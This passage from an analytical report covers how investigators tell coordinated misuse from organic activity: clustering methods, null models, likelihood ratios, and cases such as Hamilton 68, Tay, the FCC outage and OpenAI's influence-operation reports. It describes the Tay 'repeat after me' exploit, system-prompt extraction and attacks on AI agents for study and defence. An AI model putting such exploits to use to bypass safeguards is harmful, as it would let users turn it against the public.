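The third step is to compute how similar each pair of accounts is, often with cosine similarity. This measure treats each account as a list of weighted counts and scores how closely the proportions of two lists match, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical proportions). Suppose two accounts have each sent one of those common prompts and one of the rare ones. Their similarity is about 0.02 if they share only the common prompt and about 0.98 if they share only the rare one. Without the weights, it would be 0.5 in both cases.

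Investigators then draw a network in which each account is a point and a line joins each similar pair. They erase lines weaker than a set threshold. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 1% of lines in one of their studies and the strongest 0.5% in two others. Each group of accounts that remains connected is a cluster. This method is simple, but it can put dissimilar accounts in the same cluster. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together even if A and C have nothing in common.

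Finally, someone reviews what the accounts in each cluster did. Pacheco and colleagues recommend this manual inspection because the calculation can't show whether a group is malicious or whether it consists of people or software.

### What the method finds, and what else it picks up

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on Twitter data in five ways. When they linked accounts that had used the same username at different times, they found a cluster of six accounts that had passed seven usernames among themselves. Some names belonged to supposed pro-Trump groups and some to anti-Trump groups, and the accounts had posed as political fundraisers to take money from both sides. Linking accounts by shared images from the Hong Kong protests produced three clusters with 315 accounts, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. Linking accounts by shared retweets about the White Helmets, a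 volunteer rescue organization in Syria, also produced separate clusters for and against the group.

The fourth test looked for accounts that had posted the same five or more hashtags in the same order on the same day, before and after the 2018 American elections. It flagged 1,809 accounts. The largest cluster on one of those days had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever somebody died from gun violence. The method correctly detected that these accounts were not independent, since the app was writing their tweets. But it could not distinguish people who had volunteered their accounts for a cause from fake accounts under one person's control.

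The last test grouped accounts that were active in the same half-hour periods, to find people who were talking up cryptocurrencies before selling them. It found some, along with a lot of unrelated spam and advertising. Timing works better when the window is short and the accounts coincide repeatedly. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the reasoning behind one such detector, which is that many people share the same link, but unconnected people are unlikely to do so repeatedly within a short time of one another.

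Automation was a poor sign of coordination. In two of the three tests where the researchers could check, bot-detection software rated most of the coordinated accounts as probably human, so looking only for bots would have missed them.

Pacheco and colleagues warn that share buttons on news sites can make strangers post identical messages, that popular memes create overlap between accounts, and that sincere activists coordinate their hashtags. Later studies support this warning. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* (2025) applied detection techniques to Facebook and mostly found activity other than influence operations, including media groups sharing their news stories, activists sharing memes and networks advertising gambling. In an example from Carnegie Mellon University, the coordinated network was a set of local accounts belonging to the broadcaster 7News.

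Public prompts have the same effect for AI developers, and people copy system prompts as well as jailbreaks. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can extract the system prompts of commercial models with more than 80% success and reuse them at no cost. Two chatbots with identical hidden instructions may therefore belong to unrelated companies.

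Members of a careful group can also avoid looking alike. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that language models have made it easy to avoid the surface signals that gave away earlier spam campaigns. The absence of identical prompts is therefore only weak evidence against a capable group. Investigators can also look for habits that survive rewording. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this for attacks on AI agents, comparing sessions by writing style and by the order in which the agents used their tools. Its score ranked a pair of sessions from the same campaign above an unrelated pair 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

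Matching sessions this way is useful for deciding what to read first, but it is too weak to settle a case. A thousand sessions make 499,500 pairs, so even a low error rate would produce more false matches than true ones. The researchers also tested the method on a benchmark they had built themselves, and they acknowledge that harmless users with similar working habits may cluster too.

### How much similarity would chance produce?

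A threshold such as "the top 0.5%" always leaves some people linked, even if they all acted independently. Investigators therefore need a null model, a calculation of how much similarity to expect if nobody coordinated.

Silva and colleagues estimate how similar two accounts would be by chance. They randomly reassign items, such as hashtags, among accounts 100,000 times, keeping each account's level of activity and, on average, each item's popularity. The p-value is roughly the share of these random results in which the two accounts are at least as similar as they really were. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, because very active accounts overlap a lot by chance. When both accounts in a pair were equally active, the typical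 similarity expected by chance rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses each to more than 0.9 at 500.

Silva and colleagues go too far in concluding that the first pair was probably coordinated and the second was not. A low p-value makes one kind of chance an unlikely explanation, but their model doesn't account for shared interests or events that prompt many people to post at once. If the p-value is high, the hashtags provide no evidence of coordination, but two accomplices could easily post enough to hide theirs.

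The method's success also varied widely. Across nine operations, the best version ranked an account from the operation above an ordinary account about 75% of the time. Its ranking was almost perfect for one Venezuelan operation, but for one Iranian operation it was right only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The answer also depends on what investigators count as chance. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested four null models on 26 known operations, separately for each type of shared action, such as reposting or using a hashtag. Under a model that assumed only that accounts act at random times within the period covered by the data, 84% of the cases fell in the range where detection should be easy. Under another, which allowed for how fast each post or link had spread among all users, the share fell to 36%. The second model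 is closer to what the shop's investigators need, since a rush of people copying a new video would not look suspicious under it. But much of the real coordination also passed for chance under this model, partly because the data contained too few ordinary accounts to show how an item normally spreads.

Finding a tight cluster is weak evidence of coordination by itself. Iannucci and colleagues classed 51 cases as impossible to detect under a model that allowed for each account's usual hours. Their search still found a significantly dense group in 47 of them, but in the typical case the group contained almost none of the operation's accounts. Both studies relied on operations that a platform had already caught, so neither shows how well these methods work against groups that hide better.

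Studies that leave out ordinary accounts can find coordination that later tests don't support. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported intentional, strategic interaction among operations from thirteen states. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, retested claims of this kind. According to Iannucci and colleagues, no statistical evidence of coordination between states remained once the comparison included ordinary accounts.

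### Turning a shared trait into odds

A null model gives only the probability of the evidence if there were no campaign, so investigators also need to estimate its probability if there were one. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the likelihood ratio. Investigators then multiply the odds they gave a campaign before seeing the evidence by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose an AI developer's past experience suggests odds of 1 to 50 that a cluster of accounts is a campaign. In a new cluster, forty accounts have all sent the same long prompt. The team estimates that this would happen with probability 0.9 in a campaign and 0.001 by chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 900. On these estimates, the odds that the cluster is a campaign rise to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

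Then somebody finds the prompt on a public forum. If forty unconnected users of that forum would produce such a cluster with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio is only 1.8. The odds of coordination are then 0.036 to 1, a probability of about 3%.

The team next finds that the forty accounts share an unusual payment trait. It estimates that the trait has a probability of 0.4 in a campaign, since many groups would use different cards, and 0.002 among unconnected users. The odds of a campaign therefore rise two-hundredfold, to 7.2 to 1. But if the accounts belong to a reseller that pays for all its customers the same way, the trait might have a probability of 0.3 without any campaign. It would then raise the odds by a factor of only 1.33.

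| Evidence | Probability in a campaign | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, no public source | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 18 to 1 |
| Same prompt, public source | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.036 to 1 |
| Public prompt and rare payment trait | 0.4 | 0.002 | 200 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Public prompt and payment trait common among a reseller's accounts | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.048 to 1 |

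*The probabilities and ratios in the last two rows are for the payment trait alone. The odds also take the public prompt into account.*

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The evidence is nearly the same in every row, but innocent people would produce it more often in some rows than in others. Investigators learn how often by looking outside the cluster, at forums, resellers and ordinary accounts.

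The team may also suspect that the prompt came from a public source it hasn't found. Suppose it puts the chance of such a source at one in ten if there is no campaign. The probability of seeing the cluster without a campaign is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.051. The likelihood ratio drops from 900 to about 18, and the odds of a campaign drop from 18:1 to about 0.35:1, so a campaign goes from very likely to unlikely.

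If the starting odds of 1 to 50 came from clusters that the developer had flagged because of identical prompts, they already take that evidence into account, and the team must not count it again.

### Clues with a common cause

Ratios can be multiplied only if each one measures what its clue adds to the earlier clues. Suppose the forty accounts also share an internet address, and that this clue, taken alone, has the same probabilities as the payment trait, 0.4 and 0.002. Multiplying by their ratio of 200 again would raise the odds from 7.2 to 1 to 1,440 to 1.

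But whoever opened the accounts with one card probably used one connection as well. If 90% of clusters with a shared payment trait also share an address, whether or not they are campaigns, the address adds no further evidence once the team knows about the payments. The likelihood ratio for the address is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, so the odds stay at 7.2 to 1.

The same problem can affect the prompt and payment traits, because a reseller that inserts its own instructions into every customer's request would create both the identical text and the shared payment method. The number of accounts can be similarly misleading. Forty accounts with the same prompt make 780 matching pairs, but a single forum post could explain all of them.

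Silva and colleagues multiplied p-values across shared retweets, hashtags and links, which modestly improved their rankings. They warn that these clues are not independent, so the results are not calibrated probabilities. A team can use such a score to help decide which accounts to examine first, but can't report it as the chance that the accounts were innocent.

In theory, investigators can detect a weaker signal by combining several independent and equally strong types of evidence. Iannucci and colleagues found a smaller gain in their data than the theory predicted, because most pairs of accounts had only one or two types of action in common and different parts of an operation did different things.

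Evidence of coordination is stronger when an innocent explanation would not predict it. A reseller's customers may share a payment card, but they would probably ask about unrelated things, such as homework, recipes and legal letters. If one account is blocked halfway through a task and another picks up the same unfinished file an hour later, a shared card cannot explain it. Both accounts may still belong to one person, so even good evidence of a common operator does not establish that a group exists.

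### Hamilton 68

A dispute over a public tracker of Russian influence shows the risk of treating similarity between accounts as proof of common control. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American think tank project, began hosting the Hamilton 68 dashboard in August 2017. It displayed the hashtags, topics and links that about 600 Twitter accounts were promoting, and journalists and politicians cited it widely.

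The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* describes how the team chose the accounts. The team first identified three networks of thousands of accounts each. The first started from openly pro-Russian users and their followers, the second from people who had spread disinformation in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and the third from apparent bots that boosted such material. The team then scored the accounts by how much they interacted with others in the network and how closely they resembled the accounts it had started from.

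The team reviewed the final list by hand and estimated that it was at least 98% accurate, so up to 12 accounts might be irrelevant. It kept the names secret, partly because exposed accounts would change their behavior and partly because it did not want to accuse even one person wrongly.

The team said its list of accounts "linked to Russian influence" included accounts that the Russian government probably controlled, sincere supporters of Russia with little or no connection to the government, and people whom the first two groups had influenced, perhaps without their knowledge. About six months after the launch, the alliance's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* added that no single entity controlled the network and that a hashtag's appearance on the dashboard did not mean Russia had made it popular.

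Unlike other critics, Twitter's staff could see the dashboard's requests for Twitter data, and they used them to reconstruct its list of accounts. A journalist published their internal emails in January 2023. According to Racket News' *Move Over, Jayson Blair*, they found 644 accounts, of which only 36 were registered in Russia and 86% were in English. The staff concluded that most belonged to "legitimate people" in the United States, Canada and Britain, and in one email they described the accounts as "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, complained that the dashboard would lead people to mistake conservative conversations for Russian ones. The Twitter Files thread quotes the ultimatum he proposed: "you release the list or we do". Colleagues urged caution, and Twitter never challenged the dashboard openly.

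The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied that it had never described all the accounts as Russian bots and that reporters had ignored its repeated corrections. It had wanted to study the overall behavior of a network, so it was not surprised that the network included genuine Americans. It also pointed out that Twitter's later data contained more than 5,000 mentions of #releasethememo, one of the disputed hashtags, by accounts that Twitter had tied to foreign operations. At the time, though, the alliance had estimated that Russian-linked accounts produced a very small part of that hashtag's traffic.

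The reply also says that the team did not individually review or verify all the accounts, which is hard to reconcile with the manual review described in 2017. Racket News concluded that nobody had looked at the list, but that is too strong, because the original document reports that the review removed accounts that used a particular automation app. The team could have read through the list and deleted some entries without checking who owned the rest.

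Twitter's figures on language and country are weaker evidence than they look, because a Russian operation aimed at Americans would write in English and could hide where its accounts came from. The staff's judgment that most of the accounts belonged to real Westerners matters more, and the alliance did not dispute that the list included such people. *Move Over, Jayson Blair* calls the project a scam, but the published caveats count against deliberate fraud. They also confirm that the dashboard could not support the headlines journalists based on it.

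The claimed accuracy of 98% measured whether accounts were relevant to Russian influence, not how many of them Russia controlled. The team had also selected many of the accounts because they promoted certain themes, so finding those themes on the dashboard was not evidence that anyone had directed the accounts. Outsiders could not check either point while the list of accounts was secret. The alliance closed the dashboard in December 2018, and its successor, Hamilton 2.0, follows only accounts whose connection to a government is public.

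## Can a crowd without an organizer count as an attack?

Investigators may establish that people influenced one another and still not know whether anybody organized them. The furniture shop's fifty complainants could have typed the same odd sentence in a directed campaign, with a rival firm hiring them to do it on Monday morning. They could have answered an open call, such as a message-board post urging strangers to make the sofa bot swear. Or they could have copied a viral trick from a funny screenshot. A surge of ordinary interest is easier to rule out here, because customers asking about a sale might overload the chatbot but would not make it swear.

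A crowd without an organizer can count as an organized attack if people knowingly join in on an open call that names a target and a harmful aim. The call then serves as their shared plan, even though no one is in command. People who copy a trick for their own amusement are engaged in organic misuse, however many there are.

| | Before the event | Roles | Start | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed campaign | Private messages, test runs, tools built in advance | Different people supply tools, launch the activity and publicize it | When the organizers choose | Follows instructions and stops when the organizers call it off |
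| Open call | Little except the call itself | Few, and people choose their own | Soon after the call | Among people who read the call |
| Imitation of a trick | Nothing | None | One person's discovery, often by accident | After each public post that shows the trick |
| Ordinary interest | Nothing by the users, though a company or broadcaster may have planned an announcement | None | After a launch, broadcast or news story | Follows the audience, who use the service for its normal purpose |

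A shared start time is the weakest of these signs, because one television program can send thousands of strangers to a website in the same minute. A division of roles is stronger evidence, since strangers rarely take on different jobs in one operation without arranging it. Planning usually happens in private channels that a developer can't read, so failing to find any is only weak evidence that there was none.

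### Tay

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman and was meant to entertain people aged 18 to 24. Anyone could talk to it on Twitter, Kik or GroupMe. Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016).

Tay also had a simpler function that posted whatever a user wrote after typing "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to provoke an anti-Semitic remark, got a polite refusal, and then used this function to make Tay post the remark. Other users abused Tay's photo-captioning function by having it caption a picture of Hitler.

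The best public timeline comes from Exploring Possibility Space (2016), the personal blog of an outside analyst who worked from tweets and message-board threads. He found that the first thread about Tay on /pol/, a politics board on the anonymous forum 4chan, was posted at 11:00 that morning. Know Your Meme puts it at about 2 p.m. Eastern, which is the same time if the blog's times are Pacific. The thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations with Tay.

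For nearly six hours, according to the blog, the board's users provoked Tay "essentially at random" and showed no knowledge of how it worked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered the phrase "repeat after me" by chance. Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on /pol/ with an example. BuzzFeed News reports that others noticed what people could make Tay say and joined in, and that word also spread on 8chan, a similar forum.

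Tay was soon praising Hitler and wishing death on feminists. Microsoft took it offline less than a day after launch and deleted many of the tweets. Almost a week later, the company accidentally switched Tay back on while working on it, as Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) records.

Microsoft's claims about Tay's users grew stronger over those first days. In its first statement, quoted by Snopes, it called some of Tay's responses "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". A spokesperson then told BuzzFeed News about "a coordinated effort by some users". On Friday, Microsoft apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It also admitted a "critical oversight" in its preparations. The post did not identify the vulnerability or give any evidence that the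 users had coordinated.

The public evidence only loosely fits the word "coordinated". The first known thread appeared after the launch, so nothing suggests planning beforehand. Nobody on the board had a working method until a Twitter user found one by accident, and the method then spread through public posts, a pattern typical of imitation.

Still, the thread gathered people around a common target, and some may have been answering a call. Accounts of its wording differ. Know Your Meme says only that a post told the board that Tay existed. A later retrospective, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says the post encouraged users to flood Tay with racist and misogynistic language. If the retrospective is right, the thread was an open call with a harmful aim, and those who knowingly answered it took part in a loosely organized attack. Twitter users who saw a screenshot and tried the trick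 themselves were not part of that attack.

Microsoft could have tested its claim with its logs, which outsiders lacked. It could have checked whether "repeat after me" became much more common after 16:55 and whether the same accounts had already been harassing Tay that morning. But a jump after 16:55 could have come from people answering an open call or imitating each other, so Microsoft would also have needed to know what the posters had asked people to do.

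Some of Tay's bad output did not depend on the repeat function. According to the report in the AI Incident Database, The Verge searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed, while some of the strangest were not. In the blog's example, Tay linked the comedian Ricky Gervais with Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism without being told to repeat anything. The analyst considered this an ordinary failure of text generation. CNN (2016) adds that some users got Tay to agree with hateful statements by other means.

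The "repeat after me" weakness is not evidence of coordination, even for the copied tweets, because it worked just as well for one person acting alone as for an organized group.

It is also unclear whether the abuse changed what Tay had learned. BuzzFeed News reported that Tay absorbed the hate speech and began to produce it on its own. The blog's author first made a similar claim, then withdrew it the same day because he couldn't find a case in which Tay later reused text that users had fed it this way. He had no access to Tay's code or logs, so his failure to find one is only modest evidence against the claim.

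### The FCC's comment system

When the harm is an overload, investigators cannot rely on the content of the output to show hostility. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a service with traffic from many machines until ordinary users can't reach it. A flash crowd, which is a sudden surge of genuine visitors, can also make a service unreachable.

On May 7, 2017, the comedian John Oliver asked viewers of his HBO program to send comments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator. He wanted them to support net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The agency's comment system became hard to reach that night.

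The next day, the FCC (2017) published a statement in which its chief information officer, David Bray, reported multiple DDoS attacks. He called them "deliberate attempts by external actors" who "were not attempting to file comments themselves". *TV host, not hackers, initiated FCC system malfunction* (Federal Times, 2018) quotes an email in which Bray wrote that he was "99.9% confident" and that Oliver had "invited the 'trolls'", including 4chan users. He thought that hostile strangers had answered Oliver's open call.

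In August 2018, the FCC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found little to support the FCC's report of DDoS attacks. PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen* (2018) quotes the signs of coordination that the investigators looked for: identical requests, identical user-agents (the labels with which browsers and programs identify themselves) and large waves of simultaneous activity. The investigators found no such evidence, and the FBI told them it had no intelligence about a coordinated attack. They concluded that the likely causes were a flash crowd from Oliver's program and heavy traffic that the system's design had generated.

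Traffic rose one minute after the program tweeted its link, according to Fox Business' *John Oliver viewers, not hackers, responsible for FCC system outage*. This timing is good evidence that the program set off the surge, but it doesn't show what the visitors wanted, because some viewers may have been trolls. Automation doesn't show their intent either, because the traffic seemed to be a mixture of human and automated requests, according to the inspector general, quoted in InsideSources.

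High Tech Forum's *John Oliver's Attacks on the FCC* dismisses the distinction between a flash crowd and a "non-traditional" DDoS attack as a "legalistic word game". Servers do fail in the same way under either, but Bray made a claim about intent when he said that the people responsible were not trying to comment. Viewers who tried to file comments were using the system for its purpose, even if they all arrived at once.

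Gizmodo's *Here's the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack* quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the agency's reports were, at best, "the result of a rush to judgment". The FCC had never classified the event internally as a security incident or prepared the documents its procedures required. Two FBI employees told investigators that the agency would first have needed to analyze its logs thoroughly.

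The inspector general's findings also have limits. The logs were not readily available, and the investigators could not rule out individual attempts to disrupt the system. They judged any such activity to be tiny compared with the viral traffic and did not believe it had measurably affected the service. A friend of Bray's told Gizmodo that the investigators had never contacted him, which is surprising. Gizmodo's headline suggests the attack was invented, which goes further than the rush to judgment described in the quoted findings.

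### The ChatGPT outage

In November 2023, the explanation changed in the opposite direction. ChatGPT had several outages in the week that OpenAI introduced new features at its developer conference. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said use of the features was far exceeding the company's expectations. The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023) reports that OpenAI was staggering the release of the features and expected more instability.

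OpenAI's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), begins just after noon Pacific time on November 8. The company reported a fix within 40 minutes, but the outages continued. At 19:49, OpenAI attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Cyber-Attackers Behind Persistent ChatGPT Outage* noted that this was the first potential cause the company had given for that week's outages.

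OpenAI described what the traffic resembled and named no attacker. It had reason for this caution because, according to The Stack, its engineers had mistaken the rush of real users at ChatGPT's launch for a DDoS attack.

American court documents later supplied much stronger evidence. In March 2024, FBI agent Elliott Peterson swore in *Affidavit* that a group called Anonymous Sudan had attacked OpenAI and caused intermittent outages. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charges two alleged members of the group and dates the attacks on OpenAI's servers to November 7 and 8. Both documents contain allegations rather than court findings.

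The group had claimed responsibility for the attack in posts on the messaging service Telegram, but the claim alone was poor evidence that it was responsible. The group sold access to its attack tool and advertised it in the same posts, so it gained from any outage it could take credit for. Peterson notes that it publicized a Facebook outage in March 2024, and that he later heard through a third party that the outage had internal causes.

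Records from the group's own servers were more useful. Peterson found that the tool had more than 100 users, including paying customers, so tracing an attack to the tool would not have shown that the group's leaders had ordered it. He looked at which account had launched each attack, and matched many of the attacks the group had claimed to commands from the administrator's account. Victims often saw only the relay devices that forwarded the traffic, so OpenAI could have recognized an attack from its own logs without learning who was responsible.

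The alleged operation looks like a directed campaign. According to the indictment, some members ran the servers and launched attacks, one wrote code, another supplied a set of attack tools and another acted as spokesperson. Before later attacks on PayPal, the group announced a 30-second test. Peterson also describes interviewing the main suspect's sibling when a Telegram post announced a new attack. At Peterson's request, the sibling phoned the suspect, then reported that the attack had stopped, and the post disappeared. Peterson had not independently verified that attack, but if the call did stop it, the suspect had more control than someone who issues an open call usually has.

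Altman's explanation may also have been partly right, since a service already near capacity is easier to overwhelm. An earlier outage, from 5:42 to 7:16 a.m. on November 8, is still unexplained. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2023) records OpenAI's statement that it had "identified the problem and implemented a fix", which could mean that OpenAI repaired its own systems or that it blocked hostile traffic.

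### What the label changes

The usual response to a DDoS attack is to filter out the hostile traffic and call the police. Filtering a flash crowd would have shut out the people whose comments the FCC was supposed to collect. The agency instead needed a better system and some warning. Its managers knew that Oliver's program was considering an episode on net neutrality, but they did not tell the technical staff, who might have been able to prepare. By August 2018, the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, was describing a "flawed comment system" and money to redesign it, according to Next TV's *FCC Report Finds HBO's Oliver-Incented Deluge Crashed Agency's Electronic Comment System* (2018).

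Banning the worst accounts would have left Tay's "repeat after me" function available to everyone else. The blog's author therefore blamed Microsoft's software testing for failing to find and remove the function. Microsoft accepted responsibility for an oversight, but calling the incident an attack directed attention to the users.

Developers and agencies have an interest in the answer, because an attack makes an outage look like somebody else's fault and overwhelming demand makes it look like a sign of success. After the FCC's explanation was discredited, Pai, in *Chairman Pai Statement On Office Of Inspector General Report*, blamed Bray for giving him, Congress and the public inaccurate information. The inspector general had also made a referral to federal prosecutors over what the agency told Congress, but they declined to bring charges. Senator Ron Wyden, who had questioned the FCC about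 the supposed attack, called the story "convenient cover to ignore the voices of millions of people".

Attackers may also want an incident to be called an attack. On November 8, Anonymous Sudan posted that it would force OpenAI to admit that the outage was a DDoS attack, as it believed it had forced Microsoft to do earlier that year. OpenAI acknowledged the traffic pattern in its log but did not mention the group.

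Once an organization has published a label, others tend to copy it. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, an early catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that average Twitter users "coordinated together" and poisoned Tay's training data. The copy in Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page* lists only one source for this, Microsoft's own post. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces a later entry from MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of the same kind. That entry still describes a "coordinated attack" and names 4chan users as the actor. A reader who found the claim in all three places might think three organizations had investigated it.

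## How have AI developers linked accounts to misuse campaigns?

Microsoft published its conclusion about Tay without the evidence. AI developers now publish regular reports on campaigns that misused their models, and these usually include at least some of the evidence. Threat-intelligence teams do this work, looking for organized misuse that automatic safeguards have missed. OpenAI staffs its team with analysts, investigators and security engineers.

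### From a lead to a ban

The lead that starts an investigation often comes from the developer's own systems. In a talk that OpenAI (2026) published in June, two of its investigators, Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang, explained that AI agents search the company's data overnight for activity that resembles known campaigns. An investigator may find five possible cases waiting in the morning.

Other leads come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) credits a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company. The tip led Anthropic to a user in the Central African Republic who was writing pro-Russian material for a local radio station. OpenAI supplied another lead after seeing banned users return to its platform, and Anthropic then found someone generating batches of 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous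 Kenyan opinion.

The team next looks for related accounts, but it can infer little from their number about how many people are involved. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. In 2024, OpenAI found a single customer whose software was writing for what looked like hundreds of social media personas.

Investigators then compare the model's output with what appears on other sites. Anthropic notes that an AI developer may see a campaign while its operators are still building it, but loses sight of it once it goes live. Matching text can show where the output went. In one Russian operation, a user asked ChatGPT for about six tweets on Ukraine, and OpenAI found six of them on X within about half a day. Because nobody else had the text, the first account to post each tweet must have got it from the user, directly or through somebody else. Accounts that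 posted it later could have copied it.

Before banning an account, OpenAI's investigators have to consider other explanations, such as that the suspect is an ordinary person commenting on their own country's politics. They present the evidence to colleagues and need internal approval. Sometimes they drop a case halfway through because they find no violation.

After banning accounts, developers often share what they have learned with other companies. In 2024, OpenAI told Meta about a romance scam in Cambodia. Meta removed far more accounts than OpenAI had reported and sent back indicators that helped OpenAI find more scam centers. Publishing an operation's methods can disrupt it further, since operators who depend on secrecy then find it harder to continue.

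### Evidence of origin and evidence of coordination

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in the People's Republic of China (PRC). Users in one cluster, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", generated comments and images blaming AI data centers for higher American electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold this view, so OpenAI could not have identified the operators from the opinion alone.

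One sign of the users' origin was that they wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. They also connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Zhang added in the talk that they were active during Beijing business hours. OpenAI also had indications that they worked for a private Chinese technology company. Work reports that they asked ChatGPT to edit suggested that the company served provincial governments.

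Simplified Chinese and Beijing office hours would also fit users in Singapore, which shares the script and time zone, though those users would not need a VPN to reach ChatGPT. The work reports are better evidence because they concern the employer and its clients, but they are still the operators' own accounts. In the scam cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI warns that it could not verify what the scammers had typed about their victims and earnings. An employee might exaggerate results to please a client, but would have less reason to make up the client.

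Separate evidence pointed to coordination. The users asked for comments written as if by Americans from various backgrounds, and a set of probably fake X accounts posted them. They also requested code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. One of their reports outlined a plan for Facebook that included believable everyday personas, accounts that would amplify one another, and backups in case Facebook removed some. It recommended keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not detect the coordination.

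The plan is strong evidence that the operators wanted to make a few people look like many, because someone with a sincere opinion would have no use for it. It doesn't show how many people were involved. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a social media team, but it did not publish the number of ChatGPT accounts or the technical traces that linked them. Readers can see why OpenAI connected the cluster to a campaign, but not why it included any particular account.

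Evidence of a connection to China can't replace evidence of coordination, or vice versa. A student in Beijing who disliked data centers could use ChatGPT through a VPN while acting alone, and an American marketing agency could run fake personas without any connection to China.

OpenAI depends on data centers, so it had an interest in exposing a foreign campaign against them, but its investigators did not overstate the campaign's importance. Zhang said that the American debate over data centers had begun long before the campaign and that some of the posts had about three views, probably including his own and Nimmo's.

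### How OpenAI joined two networks on X

The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons criticizing American tariffs and technology policy. One user called the social media accounts the cluster ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI had separately noticed X accounts complaining that somebody had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI says this claim was entirely false.

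None of the complaining accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not connect them to the cluster by matching text. It relied instead on their public activity on X.

| Link | How unconnected people could produce it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Complaining accounts reposted a post that a "Tech and Tariffs" user had generated with ChatGPT | By coming across the post | Fairly strong, because most of the operation's posts had little or no engagement and the complaining accounts amplified its X accounts repeatedly |
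| Accounts from both networks quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours | By reacting to a popular post | Weak if many ordinary users quoted it too, but OpenAI found that every account quoting it appeared fake |
| The quoting accounts all dated from late 2025 and had few posts and few or no followers | By joining X in the same months as many other people | Weak alone |
| X appears to have suspended all of them independently of OpenAI | By breaking X's rules separately | Supports the view that they were fake, but says little about who controlled them |

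The check on the other quoting accounts matters most, because a few fake accounts would have been weak evidence if hundreds of ordinary people had also quoted the post. OpenAI may have judged the accounts fake partly because they were new and had few followers. If so, the creation dates and follower counts are already part of the second link and should not count as a third.

A business that sells fake engagement could also explain all four links. If two unrelated clients had hired it, its accounts would have reposted material for both. The business might have created the accounts in bulk in the same months, and X might have suspended them together. This explanation is consistent with OpenAI's conclusion that the accounts were likely part of one network. It is less certain that one client ordered both campaigns, and OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

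OpenAI was more cautious about linking "Tech and Tariffs" to an older Chinese operation. An X account from "Tech and Tariffs" had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in the older operation had already shared. OpenAI said this was not enough to establish a connection conclusively, which is sensible because anyone can copy a public image.

### Private records and public pages

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a campaign built around the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. The report separates what the operators did with AI from what they did without it, so readers can see which findings depend on OpenAI's private records.

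The claim that the operators were in Russia is based on ChatGPT records. The users wrote in Russian, connected through VPNs and told the model to hide linguistic signs that they were Russian. They generated posts promoting the institute. One of them made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity. Outsiders can find the posts and channels but can't see the prompts.

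The findings about the institute come mostly from public pages. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong authors. One page referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and some other Slavic languages, so the page was probably a machine translation. The website also published a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia.

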